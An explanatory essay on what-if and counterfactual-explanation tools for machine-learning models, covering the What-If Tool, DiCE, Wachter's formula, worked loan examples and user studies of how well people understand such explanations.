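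### Whether Google still maintains it

Google has largely stopped developing the What-If Tool. The latest release, version 1.8.1, came out on 12 October 2021, and the main code changed only six times between January 2022 and February 2025, according to RepositoryStats' *what if tool* (2025), a page of statistics about the code. PyPI, the public index of Python software, still listed 1.8.1 as the current version in November 2026. In November 2022, a developer answered a request on Google Groups' *What-If Tool* discussion list by saying there were "no plans to add new features such as this". TensorBoard now labels the tool unsupported and directs users to a successor, the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT).

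The What-If Tool has also lost some of the Google infrastructure it relied on. Robinson and Wexler's *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform models* announced a direct connection to models that customers ran on Google's AI Platform, but Google Cloud shut down that platform's prediction service in April 2025. According to a reply on GitHub, the tool has no built-in support for models on the replacement, Vertex AI, so users have to write a connecting function in Python. This brings back some of the coding that the tool was supposed to remove.

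LIT began as a tool for language models. A month after the What-If Tool's last release, Wexler (2021) announced in *New features and new data modalities in LIT* that LIT could also handle images and tables, with partial dependence plots and new counterfactual methods. PAIR, the Google group behind both tools, says on its project page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, that users can edit a case by hand or have the program generate variations, then view two cases or two models side by side. PAIR also says that a small team is actively developing LIT.

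Other companies offer similar features. Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* describes a dashboard with curves for individual cases and generated what-if cases. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which a language model builds a what-if interface from a plain-language request. This could reach some of the people the What-If Tool's developers had to give up on, though a user who can't program would struggle to notice if the language model had set up the wrong question.

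### An experiment with an admissions model

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of whether editing a model's inputs helps ordinary people understand it. The researchers used published statistics about real applicants to invent 100 applicants to a US graduate school, each with fifteen attributes, including test scores and grades. Two of the researchers sorted the applicants into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept, and the team trained a linear model on those judgments.

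Cheng and colleagues recruited 202 people through Amazon's crowdwork site and kept 199 after an attention check. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms. Each participant received one of five versions at random. The control group saw only a list of the attributes the model considered. Two groups had an interactive interface, where they could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update. The other two had a static interface, where they could browse a fixed set of applicants. One interface of each type was "white-box", with a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. The others were "black-box" and showed only attributes and decisions, with 20 applicants in the static version.

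Participants then took a 12-question quiz, with a bonus of up to $3 for correct answers. In four questions, they chose which of several changes would help an applicant most, such as a higher verbal score or a higher maths score. In five, they predicted a decision or chose the strongest of several applicants. The remaining three addressed a problem with most quizzes of this kind, which is that people can answer correctly without having learned anything about the model. Nearly everyone will say that better grades improve an applicant's chances, for example. So Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes to keep people from relying on common sense. Participants might have to say what happens if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rises from 40 to 70.

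The averages below come from adding the reported effects to the control group's figures.

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Control: list of attributes | 4.63 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.18 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 5.97 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.94 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.50 | 11.9 |

According to the paper's text, all four interfaces significantly beat the control. But in its table of results, the static black-box version's gain of 0.55 answers is not statistically significant. People may have learned very little from browsing 20 applicants and their decisions.

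Cheng and colleagues report that interactivity added 2.06 correct answers and 4.75 minutes, and that showing the inner workings added 1.09 correct answers. These numbers are probably too high as a comparison between interfaces. The baseline of 4.88 answers lies between the scores of the control group and the static black-box group, so the analysis seems to have pooled the two. In a direct comparison of the interfaces, interactivity added 1.5 to 1.8 answers and a little over four minutes, which is still a clear effect. Showing the inner workings added 0.6 to 0.8 answers, which is less certain because the reported differences between single groups and the control have standard errors of about 0.45.

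People who could edit the inputs also felt they understood the model better, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The bar chart improved quiz scores but not self-reported understanding, perhaps because it showed people how complicated the model was. Even people who had the chart and could edit the inputs got more than a third of the questions wrong.

No interface changed trust significantly, and all the differences from the control were within a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision however it worked, or that they wanted a chance to argue their case to a person. A few distrusted the model because of the unnamed attributes, but every group saw those. The result is reasonable, because learning how an admissions model weighs test scores gives people no particular reason to think it weighs them well.

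It is harder to tell why editing worked, because the study did not give its groups equal information. The static black-box group could see 20 applicants, while the interactive groups could create as many as they liked and choose informative ones. Two applicants from a fixed set usually differ in many attributes, so it is hard to tell which attribute changed the decision. Someone with an editor can change one attribute and leave the other fourteen alone. A laboratory experiment from 2026 did give all its groups equal information. Time is another possible explanation, since the people who edited spent well over 50% longer on the task.

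The quiz may also have favoured the editors. Seven of its 12 questions asked about the effect of a change to an applicant, which the interactive interface computes. The paper says participants explored the interface and then completed the survey, but it also refers to time spent using the interfaces "to answer quiz questions". If the interface stayed open, some people could have looked up the answers, which would still be useful in practice but is different from understanding the model.

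The quiz could hardly test whether people spot wrong decisions, because the only standard for a right decision was the opinion of the two researchers who labelled the applicants. Liu and colleagues later tested editing the inputs on decisions with known answers.

### Conditions that hide each other

Cheng and colleagues' model was linear, which suits people who change one input at a time. Many decision rules are harder to test this way. For example, if a lender refuses any applicant whose debt is too high or whose income it hasn't verified, an applicant with both problems will still be refused after fixing only one.

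| Debt | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | Unverified | Refused |
| Acceptable | Unverified | Refused |
| Too high | Verified | Refused |
| Acceptable | Verified | Approved |

An applicant who fails both tests opens a what-if tool, lowers the debt and is still refused. They restore the debt, mark the income as verified and are refused again. They could easily conclude that neither input matters, although the decision depends only on these two. The one-case curves are just as misleading, because both are flat. A flat curve exposed a bug for the researcher at the technology company, but here the model is working as intended.

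An averaged curve does better in this example. If 70 out of 100 applicants have a verified income, setting everyone's debt to an acceptable level gets 70 approvals, and setting it too high gets none. The curve therefore shows that debt matters to the model, but this applicant couldn't learn from it that paying off the debt will achieve nothing until the lender has also verified their income.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different profiles. Changing one feature of a profile gives 10 × 4 = 40 others, and changing exactly two gives another 720 (45 pairs of features, with 16 combinations of new values for each pair). At ten seconds per edit, the 40 single changes take about seven minutes, the 720 double changes take two hours, and the whole set would take about three years without a break.

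If each feature adds its points independently, as in the simple loan score, and the tool displays the score, a user can work out all 9,765,625 results by addition from those 40 edits. The edits aren't enough when features interact, and a user testing a black box doesn't know in advance whether the features interact. If the tool shows only "approved" or "refused", the user learns even less, because an edit that changes the score without crossing the cut-off appears to have no effect.

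The simplest remedy is to keep each edit, even if it seems to have no effect, and try the next one on top of it. The applicant would then lower the debt, leave it low, verify the income and see an approval. Software could make this easier, but *PRAXA* (2025), an analysis of 141 publications on what-if analysis, finds that existing systems mostly support single-step interactions even though their users reason in several steps.

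A program can also vary two features together across their ranges and plot the results as a surface. For this applicant, the surface for debt and income verification would show refusals everywhere except in one corner. With ten features there are 45 such surfaces, a lot to look through but not impossible. If the lender added a third condition that the applicant also failed, all 45 would show only refusals.

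The What-If Tool's search for the nearest case with another outcome doesn't have this limit, because a real approved applicant must have passed every test. The comparison would show both the lower debt and the verified income, though perhaps with irrelevant differences such as age. The search also needs a reasonably similar approved applicant in the data. A program can instead search for a set of changes that would alter the outcome.

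### Cases that could not exist

Editing can also go wrong when the new case is unrealistic. The refused loan applicant raised their income to $50,000 in the what-if tool and got an approval. They then found a new job that paid that much, but their years in the current job fell to zero. Their score became 10 + 0 − 3 = 7, which is lower than the 8 they started with. The tool computed the score correctly for the numbers entered, but it kept years in the job fixed when in real life they would have changed along with income.

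Medicine has many links of this kind. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of blood pressure and heart rate, which often rise together, and advises designers to take such correlations into account. One expert quoted there describes adjusting a patient's medicines and doses to see how blood pressure would respond. The answer depends on what the drugs do to the body, and a model that has only learned which patients tend to have high blood pressure can't be relied on to predict that.

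Linked features also complicate tests for discrimination. Wexler and colleagues suggest asking whether a woman would have got a loan "if she were male instead of female". Changing the field for sex leaves her occupation, working hours and career breaks as they were. If the decision stays the same, the model may still put women at a disadvantage through those other features. A changed decision is much more informative, because only that field was different.

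Changing one field alone is sometimes right, as when a clerk has mistyped an applicant's income. The correction affects no other field, so the what-if tool gives the correct new result. Users need to know whether they are correcting a record or imagining that the applicant's circumstances were different, because the same edit can give the right result for a correction but the wrong one for a hypothetical.

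A model may also behave erratically on inputs unlike any it learned from. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) describes this for models that infer the composition of an atmosphere from its spectrum, the brightness at each wavelength. Carbon dioxide affects a band of neighbouring wavelengths. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres can only occur in an atmosphere dominated by the gas, where the values at 4.2 and 4.4 would be high too. A one-feature sweep raises the value at 4.3 and leaves its neighbours low. The model's response then becomes unstable, and the curve shows its behaviour for an atmosphere that cannot exist.

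Averaged curves do this on a large scale. When the program sets everybody's age to 20, a 55-year-old with thirty years in the same job becomes a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the average includes the prediction for that impossible person. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures the effect by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from its explanations. When the features were independent, averaged curves were provably the best way to do this. When the features were related, SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features, did better. For one model trained on telescope data, the reconstruction from averaged curves was far worse than guessing the model's average output every time. The study left that dataset out of its pooled results because it dominated them, and acknowledges that this removed the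 clearest real example of the failure.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are a common remedy. To find the effect of age between 20 and 30, the program takes only people who are actually in that range. It computes each person's prediction at 30 and at 20, averages the differences, and moves on to people between 30 and 40. Adding up the averages gives a curve, and the 55-year-old never has to be 20. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the general form, which in simplified notation is:

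ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂z | feature = z] dz − C, integrated from the feature's lowest value up to x

Here f is the model's output and ∂f/∂z is how fast it changes as the feature changes. E is an average over cases that actually have the value z, and C shifts the curve so that its average is zero. ALE avoids most of the impossible cases, but it is still an average, so opposite effects in two groups can cancel out as before, and the curve doesn't show what would happen to a particular applicant.

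To carry a change in one feature through to others, the program needs a causal model, which records which features affect which. Changing jobs could then raise the income and reset the years of service in one step. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents an interactive interface built around such a model. Three experts who tried it found it comprehensive, and Hoque and Mueller report that 18 non-experts could easily understand the model's inner workings. Both groups were small, and the approach relies on someone drawing the causal links correctly. Microsoft's dashboard also offers a causal what-if, but only for models that predict a number, so it wouldn't cover an approve-or-refuse decision.

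A simpler safeguard would be to warn the user that a prediction may be unreliable when the edited case is far from every real one. The What-If Tool already computes distances between cases, so it has most of what such a warning needs. Reviewers still need to be able to test unusual combinations, such as a high income with no credit history, because real applicants can have them too, and a model trained on few people like them is more likely to get their cases wrong. Blocking unusual combinations altogether would prevent those tests.

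## Computing a change that would alter the decision

Someone using a what-if tool has to guess which inputs to edit. The applicant with too much debt and an unverified income could edit each input separately and never see the decision change. A program that computes counterfactual explanations starts from the outcome the applicant wants and searches for inputs close to the applicant's own that would produce it, changing several at once if necessary.

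### The search as a formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time without the company having to reveal how its model works. They proposed choosing the inputs x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real record, x′ is an altered copy, f(x′) is the score the model f gives the copy, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The squared term measures how far the copy's score is from y′, and the distance d(x, x′) measures how much the copy differs from the real record. The positive number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance.

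Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal weights until its errors on a fixed set of data are small. The search for x′ instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs. Wachter and colleagues start from random inputs and use a standard training method to change them in small, repeated steps that lower the total.

The program has to find a suitable λ as it runs. Take the refused applicant with an income of $40,000, a score of 8 and a target of 10, and let only income change. If the distance is the raise divided by $100,000, a raise of u × $10,000 gives a total of λ(2u − 2)² + 0.1u, which is smallest when u = 1 − 0.0125/λ.

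| λ | Suggested income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | $40,000 | 8 |
| 0.025 | $45,000 | 9 |
| 0.125 | $49,000 | 9.8 |
| 1.25 | $49,900 | 9.98 |

If λ is too small, the best solution is to leave the applicant's details unchanged. So the program solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target. In this example the score never quite reaches the target, so an applicant who raised their income to the $49,900 in the last row would be refused again. A careful developer would therefore aim slightly above the cut-off or round up.

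Nudging also needs an output that changes gradually with the inputs. If a model outputs only "approved" or "refused", small changes to the inputs usually do nothing, so the method has no direction to follow. CFNOW, as *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes it, instead first looks for any altered record that changes the decision, even if it alters more than necessary, and then improves on it.

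### Which change is smallest?

The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance. For the refused applicant, $10,000 more income, two more years in the job or no missed payment would each reverse the decision. These changes are in different units, so the program has to put them on a common scale. One simple method divides each change by the feature's range, the gap between the highest and lowest values in the lender's data. If incomes span $100,000 and missed payments run from zero to five, $10,000 more income is a change of 0.1 and one fewer missed payment is a change of 0.2.

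| Change | Distance if job tenure spans 40 years | Distance if job tenure spans 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two more years in the job | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| No missed payment | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The program recommends staying in the job for two more years if the range is 40 years, but earning $10,000 more if it is 10 years. The "smallest change" therefore depends on a choice the applicant will probably never see, even though the applicant, the scoring rule and the refusal are the same in both cases. A single customer with 40 years' service could account for the difference between the ranges.

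Wachter and colleagues suggest a scale that is less sensitive to unusual customers. For each feature k, the program finds the median, works out how far each person is from it, and takes the median of those gaps. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The distance is then

d(x, x′) = the sum, over every feature k, of |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

They call this a sensible first choice, to be refined for the task. However, if more than half of the lender's applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The developer then has to substitute another number, which determines how often the program mentions missed payments.

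The formula also adds up the changes without squaring them first. Squaring penalises one large change more heavily than several small ones. With squared distances and the 40-year range, the best answer for the refused applicant would be a raise of about $1,800, another 1.4 years in the job, and the removal of about 7% of a missed payment. Without squaring, the best answer tends to change only one feature, which is much easier to explain.

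Wachter and colleagues show the effect with real data on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam. Then they asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3.

| Distance rule | Grade average | Exam score |
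|---|---|---|
| Squared, without rescaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared, divided by each feature's standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Plain sum, divided by each feature's MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

US grade averages normally go no higher than 4, so 8.4 is impossible. The unscaled rule produced it because a one-point change counts as equally large whether the scale spans a few points or several dozen.

The search also treated race, which the data coded as 0 or 1, as an ordinary number and suggested values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer answer. The answers for both black students then included a change of race to white, which is direct evidence that the model used race against them. The answers for the white students never included a change of race, although they came from the same model. As Wachter and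 colleagues point out, an explanation that leaves out race doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

The same problem affects ordinary mistakes. Suppose again that a clerk entered the missed payment in error. With the 40-year range, removing that payment is the furthest of the three changes, so the program reports job tenure. This tells the applicant something true about the model but gives them no reason to check the incorrect entry. Wachter and colleagues hope that people will use counterfactuals to check their data, which is one reason they let features vary independently, an approach that suits typing errors. But a search meant to find errors should also assign a smaller distance to changes in fields that are likely to be wrong. The MAD doesn't do this, because it measures how much applicants differ from one another.

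### Asking for several answers

One remedy is to report more than one change. Since each search starts from random inputs, Wachter and colleagues suggest running it several times and keeping the different answers. Repeated runs can also keep finding the same one. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a program called DiCE that looks for a whole set of answers together and rewards the set for being varied. For k answers c₁ to c_k, it minimises

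(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

Here y is the outcome the applicant wants, and the loss penalizes answers that fail to produce it. The middle term is the answers' average distance from the applicant. K is a table with one entry for every pair of answers, equal to 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant, a single number computed from the whole table. For two answers a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if the answers are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Mothilal and colleagues tried various weights and settled on λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.

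Suppose DiCE had to choose two of the three changes in the loan example, with the 40-year range. All three win approval, so the penalty is taken as zero here. (The real program averages distances over the features instead of adding them, which gives the same order.)

| Pair of answers | Average distance from applicant | Distance between answers | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and income | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.21 |
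| Job and missed payment | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.30 |
| Income and missed payment | 0.150 | 0.30 | 0.41 | −0.33 |

The program chooses the answers with the lowest total, so it reports income and the missed payment. It drops job tenure, the nearest answer, because an answer close to the applicant is usually also close to the other answers. This is a drawback when the aim is to find the least demanding change, but the result is much more useful for checking the decision because it now shows the clerk's mistake.

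DiCE also differs from the 2017 formula in smaller ways. The formula squares the gap between score and target, which penalises a record for overshooting. If the target is a probability of 1, the search keeps raising the score long after the decision has changed. DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the record is some way past the cut-off. After the search, DiCE tries returning slightly changed numeric features to their original values, as long as the decision stays changed.

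Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, covering incomes, two kinds of credit, and bail. Even when they requested ten answers, nearly all of DiCE's were distinct and changed the decision. On the bail data, most of the ten answers from the next-best method were duplicates or failed to change the decision. In exchange for this variety, DiCE's answers were further from the original cases than those from methods that optimized only for closeness.

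Mothilal and colleagues also tried to estimate how much a person could learn from the counterfactuals, using a program as a stand-in. The program had only the original case and the counterfactuals, and it gave each new case the same outcome as the nearest of these. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, it scored 0.44 at recognising nearby cases with the desired outcome, on a scale where 1 is perfect. LIME, an established method that fits a simple formula around a case, scored 0.19. The researchers describe this as the best case for a rational reader and say that the real test has to involve people.

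### Keeping the answers possible

A varied set of answers can include some strange ones. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, the model predicts that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job earns $50,000 or less. One of DiCE's four suggestions for a higher prediction would make her a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. In the bail example, one answer changes only the defendant's race, from African-American to Caucasian. Neither answer is useful as advice, but the bail answer is worth reporting to an auditor because it is evidence of discrimination. A program that deletes every impossible change will also delete such evidence.

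DiCE lets the user set a permitted range for a feature, such as an income of no more than $200,000, or list the features that may change. Because these limits apply to one feature at a time, the search can still combine features unrealistically, as hand-editing can. Mothilal and colleagues added a filter that works on pairs of features. The user states, for example, that more education requires more time, and the program discards any answer that adds a degree without adding years of age. Nearly 80% of the answers they examined changed the person's education. More than a third of those were impossible, mostly because the person gained a degree without getting older. For people who already had advanced degrees, as many as half of the answers moved them to a lower degree.

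A stricter method searches only within a set P of plausible records. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) adds to the usual minimisation the condition that x′ belongs to P. The set might contain every combination of values that is reasonably common in the training data, or only the training records themselves, much like the What-If Tool's search for the nearest real person with the opposite outcome. One reason for the restriction is that the closest answer to a complicated model's decision can be a tiny change that means nothing to a human, like the invisible alterations to a photograph that make an image classifier mistake one object for another. However, a plausible answer is usually further from the original record.

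### What people learn from the answers

Researchers have invented many of these programs but tested few of them on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21% of those papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific property that the method was supposed to improve. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that existing tests have mixed results, and suggests that people's familiarity with the subject and the way the task is framed may matter more than the explanation.

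In one of the more careful experiments, Warren and colleagues recruited 127 people online to test a simulated app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit to drive. In the training phase, participants predicted the app's verdict in 40 cases and saw the actual verdict after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another group also saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group saw only the verdict. Everyone then predicted the verdict in 40 new cases without feedback.

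| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so no group learned very much. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, though by less than five percentage points, and did not differ significantly from the causal group. Participants still found counterfactuals much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations. The comparison is also uneven, because the counterfactual "3 units instead of 4" includes information about where the verdict changes that is missing from "because he drank 4 units".

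The type of feature made a bigger difference. People predicted more accurately when a question concerned a feature with two possible values, such as the drinker's sex or whether they had eaten, than when it concerned weight or drinking time. Between the training and test phases, they also improved on the two-valued features but not significantly on the numeric ones. This happened whether or not they had seen explanations. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values explains the difference, since the cases included 60 different drinking times. *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) extends this work. For a lender, these results suggest that "if your income had been verified" may be easier to learn from than "if your income had been $50,000", although DiCE and similar programs don't favor either.

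Kuhl and colleagues used a game to compare closest answers with plausible ones. They had 100 online participants and analysed data from 74. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. Plant 2 helped only in combination with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5. After every two rounds, players saw what they could have chosen for a better result. One group saw the closest such choice, and the other saw the closest one that appeared in the model's training data.

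By the last two of the 12 rounds, players who received the closest answers had significantly larger packs than those who received the plausible answers, the opposite of what Kuhl and colleagues had expected. Both groups rated the explanations similarly, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

Players given the closest answers were no better at saying which plants mattered. When asked which of the five were relevant, they classified 2.85 correctly on average, against 3.21 in the other group and 2.5 for random guessing. This may be because a small correction is easy to follow without understanding it. A player told to add one leaf can add it, see the pack grow and carry on. Aliens are also an unusual test of plausibility, since nobody knows what a plausible alien diet looks like. Loan applicants know that people can't get younger, so they might well react differently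 to an implausible suggestion.

### A single value or a range

Most programs return a point, such as an income of $50,000. Under the simple loan rule, any higher income would also be approved, but this isn't true of every model. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) shows a loan model's suggested income as either the point $854 or the range $412 to $1,013. The model will approve any income in that range, provided the other features are within their ranges too. Someone shown only $854 might reasonably expect $1,100 to be even better, with no warning that the model might reject it.

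In the study, 252 people saw refused applications with explanations that gave either ranges or points, and answered 12 questions. They had to identify a change that would win approval, predict the decision on a new application, or pick the feature in an approved application that was closest to causing a refusal. People given ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for people given points. Those given ranges also felt that they understood the system better, and in this study the feeling was justified, because people who reported more understanding tended to score higher. Whether the explanation was a table, a sentence or a diagram made no significant difference to the scores.

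The effect is very large, but participants could see the explanation while they answered. They could often check whether a new application fell inside a range, but with a point they had to guess, and 45 of 125 described judging by how close the application was to the point, which is unreliable. The experiment shows that a range is a better reference to have at hand, but it is weaker evidence about what people remember once the explanation is gone.

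In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) also tested memory, with much less impressive results. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with importance scores for each feature, a point counterfactual, or a range. The counterfactuals described a house that the model would value at 50,000 less.

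In the first 20 trials, only the people who saw ranges estimated the true price significantly better than those who saw no explanation. People who saw points also did better, but not significantly (p = 0.079), so the experiment did not confirm the benefit that some earlier studies had found. Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the other explanations. That is too strong, since they found no significant difference between the types of explanation, and the narrowly non-significant result for points is weak evidence that ranges are better than points.

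In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the AI's valuation before seeing it or any explanation. No group did better than another. So the ranges may have helped people use a prediction they could see, but there is no sign that they helped people better understand how the model behaved.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose between giving their own estimate and leaving the estimate to the AI. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the control group, though not when the experimenters hid three of the ten features. People's own estimates tended to be worse than the AI's, so relying on it more probably helped on average. Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, and their results can't show whether people relied on it for the right houses.

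A tool can also tell people more about the model by giving several counterfactuals. In a laboratory study with 112 people and a loan scenario, Bove and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, found that several counterfactuals produced better objective understanding and higher satisfaction than one. They were concerned that the extra examples would confuse people, and designed an interface to help compare them. A range and a set of counterfactuals both contain more information than a single counterfactual, so these studies support telling people more about where the decision changes, but they don't establish that a particular format is best.

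### Which change would people choose?

A loan applicant cares less about learning the rule than about finding a change they can make. The search relies on the assumption that a shorter distance means an easier change. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking people to choose between pairs of changes that would each turn a refused loan into an approval.

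In a pilot, 20 online workers compared pairs of options. One option in each pair was closer by the standard measure, which divides each feature's change by that feature's range. The other was closer when the researchers weighted the features by how hard they thought each was to change. Participants preferred the standard measure's choice about 64% of the time, so the researchers' weights matched their preferences less often than chance would. The comments suggest that people differ over which changes are hard. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government one than borrowed less. Another considered credit score the hardest feature to change, while someone else ranked it second easiest.

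For their main study, Choudhury and colleagues recruited 43 people for two hour-long interviews, and 41 completed both. In the first interview, each person made 25 choices, which the researchers used to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second, participants chose between the answer closest by the standard measure and the one closest by their own weights. They picked the personally weighted answer 80.2% of the time.

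The same adjustment would change the advice in the loan example. With the 40-year range, two more years in the job has a distance of 0.05 and a $10,000 raise has a distance of 0.10. If the applicant finds job tenure three times as hard to change, the weighted distance for the two years is 0.15, so the raise becomes the better suggestion.

Participants also had limits that no weighting would capture. The interviewers gradually increased a preferred change until the participant gave up on it. One person ruled out any credit score above 780 because it would take years of payments, and another couldn't see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job. Whether the numbers were round made almost no difference.

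Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights into a model of how people choose, which correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices. They acknowledge that these choices came from the same interviews that suggested the model, so it still needs testing on new people. The loans were also imaginary, and saying you would earn $5,000 more is easier than doing it. Still, the evidence against using a single distance for everybody is strong, because the participants clearly disagreed with one another. This suggests asking applicants what they can change, which requires an interface for adjusting the search.

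Some people won't want a counterfactual at all. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people explanations of a smart home's behaviour, such as a lamp switching itself on. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a refused loan applicant may want a counterfactual, while a reviewer with a hundred files to get through may prefer a causal explanation.

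### Answers that disagree

Mothilal and colleagues make a good case that counterfactuals are accurate. Unlike an explanation drawn from a simpler stand-in model, a counterfactual is always true of the original model, because the program has run the altered record through it and checked the result. There is no such guarantee when a language model merely states what would have changed its answer. Critics who raise the main objections accept that counterfactuals are accurate but argue that there are too many true answers.

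The refused applicant could win approval with $10,000 more income, with $5,000 more and another year in the job, or with many other combinations. Bove and colleagues found that reporting several options helps, but somebody still has to decide which ones, and Mothilal and colleagues note that a long list may leave people unable to choose. If the search starts from random points, the same applicant could get different answers on different days. Whoever runs the search can also influence the results through the distance rule, the weights and the limits. Mothilal and colleagues used the same weights for everyone because it seemed problematic to explain different people's decisions with different settings. Choudhury and colleagues found that a uniform setting suits some applicants much better than others, which is a reason to vary the settings. A lender could use fixed settings for the official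 explanation and let applicants adjust them for advice.

Another objection is that equally accurate models can give different answers. Suppose the lender had also considered this rule, with the same cut-off of 10:

score = (income ÷ $10,000) + 2 × years in current job − 3 × missed payments

The applicant scores 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 and is still refused. But an extra $10,000 now brings the score only to 8, while two more years in the job bring it to 11. If both rules had predicted past defaults equally well, the lender could have picked either, and that choice would have determined the advice applicants receive. The simple model and the neural network that Mothilal and colleagues trained were equally accurate, at 82% on the income data and 67% on the bail data.

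An applicant who wants to know how the lender's model behaves, or who plans to reapply before the lender changes it, needs to know only about the model that made the decision. That is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the refusal was right. "You needed $10,000 more" sounds like a fact about what makes a borrower safe, but it may only reflect which of two equally good rules the lender happened to adopt. Removing the missed payment would win approval under both rules, so a reviewer who compared them would have more reason to check that entry than any other.

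Similar people can also get very different answers. Suppose the lender records job tenure in whole years, and tenure in its data spans 21 years. For the original applicant, two more years in the job is a distance of 0.095, slightly less than the 0.10 for a $10,000 raise, so the program recommends staying in the job. An otherwise identical applicant who earns $41,000 also needs two more years but would need a raise of only $9,000, a distance of 0.09, so the program recommends the raise instead. If the two compared letters, they could easily conclude that the lender had judged them by different rules.

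Returning both answers would remove that particular discrepancy. Developers have also tried to make individual answers more robust, for example in *DiCE-Extended* (2025), a variant of DiCE. Ranges help because a small deviation doesn't take the applicant outside them. An answer can also include a safety margin. Under the original rule, an income of $55,000 gives a score of 11, so a small error in the record wouldn't reverse the approval, but the applicant has to earn $5,000 more than the lender requires.

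## Letting users steer the search

An interface can let the applicant steer a counterfactual search by adjusting some of its settings, without editing the case by hand.

### Four kinds of control

The refused applicant in the loan example scored 8 and needed 10. If job tenure spans 40 years in the lender's data, the search returns two more years in the job, the nearest of the three changes. An applicant who can stop the search from changing certain features gets other answers.

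| Features the applicant excludes | Change the search suggests |
|---|---|
| None | Two more years in the job |
| Years in the job | $10,000 more income |
| Years in the job and income | No missed payment |
| All three | None, because nothing is left to change |

Weighting is a gentler control that raises or lowers the penalty for changing a feature. The missed payment would come first only if the applicant multiplied the penalty for changing job tenure by more than four and the penalty for changing income by more than two. Few people could work that out, so designers tend to offer sliders. The applicant could also ask to see three answers, or type a follow-up question such as "What if I can't stay in this job?", which the software must translate into one of the other controls.

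Which features to exclude depends on what the applicant wants. Someone looking for advice would exclude the missed payment and so never see the clerk's mistake. An applicant checking the record should instead exclude the entries they know are right, so that the search can change only the missed payment.

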